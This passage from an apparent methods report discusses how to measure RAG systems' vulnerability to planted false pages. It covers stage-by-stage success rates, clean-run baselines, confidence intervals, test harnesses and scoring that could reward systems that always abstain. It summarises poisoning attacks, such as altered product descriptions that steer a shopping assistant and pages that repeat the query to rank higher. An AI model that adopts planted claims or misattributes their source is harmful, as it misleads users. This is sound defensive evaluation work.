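To mislead a reader about both the answer and its origin, a planted page has to reach the top $k$ (event $R$), the answer has to adopt its claim ($A$), and the citation has to credit an innocent source ($C$), one that neither supported nor caused the claim. The rate at which all three happen is

$$P(R) \times P(A \mid R) \times P(C \mid R, A)$$

Suppose that two systems each face 1,000 cases with one planted page. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

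| Stage | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieves the planted page | 600 of 1,000: 60% (57–63%) | 900 of 1,000: 90% (88–92%) |
| Adopts the false claim | 300 of 600: 50% (46–54%) | 180 of 900: 20% (18–23%) |
| Credits an innocent source | 90 of 300: 30% (25–35%) | 90 of 180: 50% (43–57%) |
| All three | 90 of 1,000: 9% (7–11%) | 90 of 1,000: 9% (7–11%) |

Both systems score 9%, since $0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.3$ and $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.5$ both equal 0.09. But System A gives 300 wrong answers and System B gives 180.

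Systems A and B also need different fixes. System A's main problem is its generator, which accepts the false claim half of the time. If it accepted the claim as rarely as System B's generator does, the overall rate would fall to 3.6%. Better citations would not correct any of System A's 300 wrong answers. System B's generator accepts the claim less often, but its retriever returns almost every planted page, and half of its wrong answers attribute the false claim to a source that didn't make it. System B's overall rate would fall to 6% with System A's retriever, or to 5.4% with System A's citation accuracy.

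These estimates assume that changing one stage does not affect the rates at later stages. But a retriever that blocks only the least convincing false pages would still let the persuasive ones through, which could change the later rates, so the operator should rerun the suite after a repair.

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, measured a real sequence of this kind by altering product descriptions so that a shopping assistant would recommend the products. In one attack, 89.5% of the altered descriptions passed a keyword search, 40.5% also passed the reranker and entered the generator's five documents, and 39.5% of the products appeared among its three recommendations. The reranker removed more than half of the descriptions that reached it, but the generator recommended nearly all the altered products it received. Choosing three of the five products at random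 would have included the altered one 60% of the time, so the generator clearly favoured it.

**Removing errors that the poison didn't cause.** Suppose that System A gives the attacker's answer to 300 questions in the poisoned run, and to 40 of the same questions in the clean run. Only the other 260 answers can be attributed to the planted page, so the adoption rate falls from 50% to 43%. If those 40 include 10 of the 90 answers that credit an innocent source, the overall rate also falls, from 9% to 8%.

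In Dahal and Xiong's test on HotpotQA, a Llama model gave the attacker's answer to 17 of 100 questions in the clean run and to 60 with one planted passage. The totals differ by 43, but comparing the runs question by question shows that the attacker's answer newly appeared on 46 questions and disappeared from three. When the researchers removed the planted passage and reran those 46 questions, the attacker's answer disappeared from 45.

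Without a clean run, a tester could badly overestimate the effect of poison. In Yigit-Sert's results, GPT-4o lost 42 right answers in the poisoned run, but it also lost 28 with clean passages. Those clean passages came from an automatic search and may not always have contained the answer. Selecting questions that a model got right once will also include some lucky guesses, which the model may get wrong on a second try. Repeating the run without documents would show how many answers are lost this way.

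**Uncertainty at later stages.** Each stage has fewer cases than the one before, so its rate is less certain. The Wilson interval, which works better than simpler formulas for small samples, makes this explicit. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ cases, it runs between

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. System B's citation rate rests on 180 cases and has an interval about 14 points wide, compared with 4 points for its retrieval rate. A system that rarely adopts false claims would leave even fewer cases. Guo's deletion tests, for example, confirmed the planted text as the cause in only five of 13 cases, and the interval for that rate runs from 18% to 64%. For a robust system, the suite therefore needs extra contaminated cases to say anything useful about citations.

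Cases that share a planted passage aren't fully independent either. Dahal and Xiong used questions that shared planted passages in groups of ten, so they resampled whole groups when estimating uncertainty for paired comparisons.

### A six-stage harness and a reporting card

The tester needs records from every stage to obtain these counts. Xu and colleagues propose a six-stage harness, a common framework for running tests. They have published a specification but no software. The right-hand column adapts the harness to the shop.

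| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| External sources | Who wrote each page, when, and whether it is planted |
| Ingestion and indexing | How the software split each page, and whether an expiry notice stayed with its deadline |
| Retrieval and reranking | Each page's rank before and after reranking |
| Context assembly | The exact text and labels passed to the generator |
| Generation | The answer, its citations and the results of any deletion runs |
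| Response and remediation | What the customer sees, and whether the error persists after the operator removes the false page |

Attacks and defences would plug into the relevant stages. One researcher could test a filter on retrieved pages, and another a check on new forum posts, without rebuilding the rest of the system. Xu and colleagues also want each defence tested against an attacker who knows everything about it except its secrets, such as passwords.

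Their reporting card describes the conditions behind a result, including the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, the configuration of the attacked system, the assumptions, and whether the attacker adapted to the defence. It also covers utility, latency and uncertainty. For the shop, the card might record that the attacker knows the topic but not the customer's exact wording, can post on the forum but not edit the help pages, and may add one page of up to 100 words. Utility would be the share of ordinary questions that the assistant still answers correctly, and latency the time it takes to answer. Without those two entries, a defence could look good even if it made the assistant too slow or too cautious to use.

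The card prevents some misleading comparisons. PoisonedRAG's reported attack success rate of 97% on Natural Questions came from five planted passages per question, written by an attacker who knew the question. RobustRAG's guarantee of 69% to 71% accuracy on one collection applies only while honest evidence outweighs false evidence. Xu and colleagues say that such figures can't be ranked against each other. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) adds that the same attack may behave differently with another retrieval strategy, so the card should include the configuration. Xu and colleagues' minimum card has no entry for citations or the clean-run rate, and a suite covering all five failures should add both.

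### One score, a profile, component tests or live audits

A single score makes it easier to choose a system. If a benchmark publishes a dozen scores, every vendor can advertise the one it won. A single score also requires the tester to decide openly how much worse a false answer is than a bad citation. But the ranking can depend on that decision. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), leaving out either of two component benchmarks reversed the order of two models on its positive measures. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of models with similar totals. The median gap in overall score was 1.24 points, but scores within categories typically differed by 4.5 to 5 points. Some of that difference is noise, since each category has fewer questions than the whole benchmark, but a buyer who cares about one category still learns little from the total.

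Yang and colleagues also say that merging accuracy on a mixed corpus with worst-case accuracy reverses rankings. Their table supports this only modestly. Under factual corruption, only DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4 change places, and Sonnet leads by less than two points.

A profile of separate scores needs no weights and shows an operator what to repair, as with Systems A and B. But it produces many results. Five outcome scores for five systems in eight conditions make 200 figures, and among 200 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about 10 would look significant even if no real differences existed. The tester can limit this problem by naming a few main measures and minimum acceptable levels before the run. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) reports eight dimensions separately but allows a weighted total if the tester declares the weights before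 scoring and justifies them for the intended use. A RAG suite should do the same, which would let a hospital and a shop calculate different totals from one profile.

Testing components separately takes fewer resources than running whole systems and isolates causes well. If a retriever test shows that repeating the user's question on a page raises its rank, the generator can't have influenced the result. But combining component results can lead to wrong conclusions about the whole system. Yin and colleagues compared attacks on a fixed set of documents with the same attacks on a full pipeline. With the keyword retriever, a planted instruction succeeded in 41% of fixed-context cases but only 12% end to end, partly because the added text made the page harder to retrieve. Another attack, which repeated the user's query, succeeded slightly more often end to end with an embedding retriever, rising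 from 54.5% to 59%. The reranker also favoured attacked documents placed late in its input, while the generator favoured early ones, so a test of either component alone would miss the other's preference.

Guo found a similar dependence on wording. In a corpus of about 500 documents, one-sentence falsehoods reached the top five results 26% to 39% of the time, compared with 97% for longer documents written by a language model. A test that gives both kinds directly to the generator would overstate the danger of the short ones, because they are retrieved less often. But retrieval is not always the stage that stops attacks. *RAG Safety* (2025), which poisoned systems that search a graph of linked facts, found retrieval more vulnerable than generation. Component tests are best used to explain failures that an end-to-end test has found.

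Live audits test the products people actually use, including ranking systems, filters and interfaces that no laboratory can reproduce. A product that recommends a fake shop has failed, even if it passed every laboratory test. But with live audits alone, an auditor can't set the eight conditions and often can't do a clean run.

Some products offer a compromise because customers can upload their own documents. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) gave the same 1,000 documents to RAG products from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, keeping each vendor's own search and generator. The researchers work for CustomGPT.ai and so had an interest in the result, but they released their records for others to check. They could also trace failures in products that showed the retrieved text. In pilot runs, a third of their own product's failures were cases where it had retrieved the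 answer but declined to give one. The eight-condition suite could also run on such products, except that the tester couldn't index one wording and pass another to the generator.

### How a system that never answers could win

A badly designed score can favor a system that never answers. Suppose a benchmark averages four percentages: correct answers, runs without the attacker's answer, runs without any other false answer, and runs without a bad citation. An assistant that scores 60%, 80%, 90% and 60% averages 72.5%. A system that always abstains scores 0%, 100%, 100% and 100%, which gives it a higher average of 75%.

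Penalising wrong answers helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. Do Rosario and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. A system that is right with probability $p$ gains by answering only if

$$p - 4(1 - p) > 0$$

so $p$ must exceed 0.8. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) gives the general rule for a required confidence $t$:

$$U_t = \frac{1}{n}\left(n_{\text{correct}} - \frac{t}{1-t}\, n_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

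A system that always abstains scores 0 at every threshold. The assistant in the example gives 60% right answers and 30% wrong ones, so at a threshold of 0.8 it scores −0.6 and again ranks below the system that always abstains. That ranking can be correct if a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good. But *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a ranking with such a system at the top is useless as a measure of capability, and recommends publishing the abstention rate beside the score. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) similarly notes that a safety rate alone doesn't penalise an agent that blocks every action.

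A better remedy is to pair the questions. One version of the corpus contains the answer and the other doesn't. For pair $i$, let $a_i$ be 1 if the system answers the answerable version correctly and $b_i$ be 1 if it abstains on the other. The paired score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i b_i$$

A system that always abstains or always answers gets zero, which is also how *AgentAbstain* (2026) scores agents. The score depends on how abstention is defined. In 17.8% of its runs where an agent should have held back, the agent did nothing risky but gave the user no explanation. Counting these runs as successes instead of failures raised one model's paired score by 24.1 points.

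Do Rosario and colleagues tested the unanswerable half with 18 "canaries", questions whose answers were missing from the uploaded documents. They asked each product every question three times. Google's product answered in 98.1% of these trials, OpenAI's in 22.2% and CustomGPT.ai's in 16.7%. Eighteen questions are too few to tell the last two rates apart. The researchers had told the OpenAI and Google products to decline when the documents lacked an answer, but their own product, CustomGPT.ai's, never received that instruction.

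A product lost 4 points for any answer to a canary, even a correct one, because the answer must have come from memory. Under the penalty rule, OpenAI's product scored 0.862, Google's 0.793 and CustomGPT.ai's 0.767, although Google's had the highest plain accuracy. Without the penalty for correct canary answers, the order would stay the same, but OpenAI's lead over Google would shrink from 0.069 to about 0.024. Most of the gap therefore comes from 18 questions and the judgement that correct answers from memory are as bad as wrong ones. That judgement suits a company's private files better than it suits general knowledge, so the suite should report canary results separately.

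### Keeping the results valid

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the questions they took from MMLU were probably in the models' training data, so the models may have answered from memory. A test suite can avoid this by asking about invented people, companies and rules. But invented facts can't test whether a model keeps a correct answer it already knows when a retrieved page contradicts it. The suite therefore also needs questions about real facts, each of them also asked without documents to check whether the model knows the answer.

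**Documents written by one model.** RAGStress tested two models from the same family as the model that wrote its errors. In Yigit-Sert's experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote all the false passages and was also one of the two models tested. A suite should use documents written by several models and some people, have people check a sample, and report results separately for each writer. If forum posts are always wrong and each item has exactly one planted page, a system can score well by discarding one forum post. Some forum posts should therefore be right, and some official pages should be out of date.

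**Judge error.** A judge's verdicts can change with the retriever. When Akarsu and colleagues switched embedding models, the judge, GPT-5.4, changed 41% of its verdicts on whether answers agreed with their documents, far more than when it judged identical inputs twice on one day. The switch changed the documents and answers in 94% of cases, so some of the changed verdicts may have been correct. A tester can't tell how many without human labels from before and after the switch.

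Judges also need the option of an "uncertain" verdict, and testers have to report how often it is used. Dahal and Xiong's judge assessed whether each answer endorsed the attacker's claim. It agreed with people on 64 of the 69 outputs for which it gave a definite verdict, but it was uncertain about another 26. Panels of judges can also have missing votes. Do Rosario and colleagues used judges from three vendors, and 815 of their 11,080 gradings initially lacked a vote because of daily usage limits. Adding the missing votes changed 12 grades, 10 of them in favour of the researchers' own product. The researchers had fixed the procedure in advance, which makes the changes easier to trust.

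The suite should include a fixed set of false pages, which is better for comparing systems, and an adaptive attacker, which is better for testing whether a defence works. The attacker should know the defence and have a stated number of attempts to get past it. The suite should report the two sets of results separately, because a skilled attacker will have a different success rate from an unskilled one.

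Test items go out of date when the real answers change, so every item needs a date and someone to recheck it. Published items can also enter training data, and a high score may then come from memorization. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* discards a benchmark's result when its contamination measure reaches 0.40. A suite that uses invented shops can limit this problem by generating new names, time limits and false pages for each round, as long as the underlying pattern changes too.

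Keeping some test items private makes it harder to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from finding wrong answer keys or unfair questions. One compromise is to publish a sample with the full scoring code, let an independent group inspect the private items, and release them once they are no longer in use. When the tester runs a commercial product on its vendor's servers, the vendor receives every question and uploaded page, so private items should be replaced after a few rounds.
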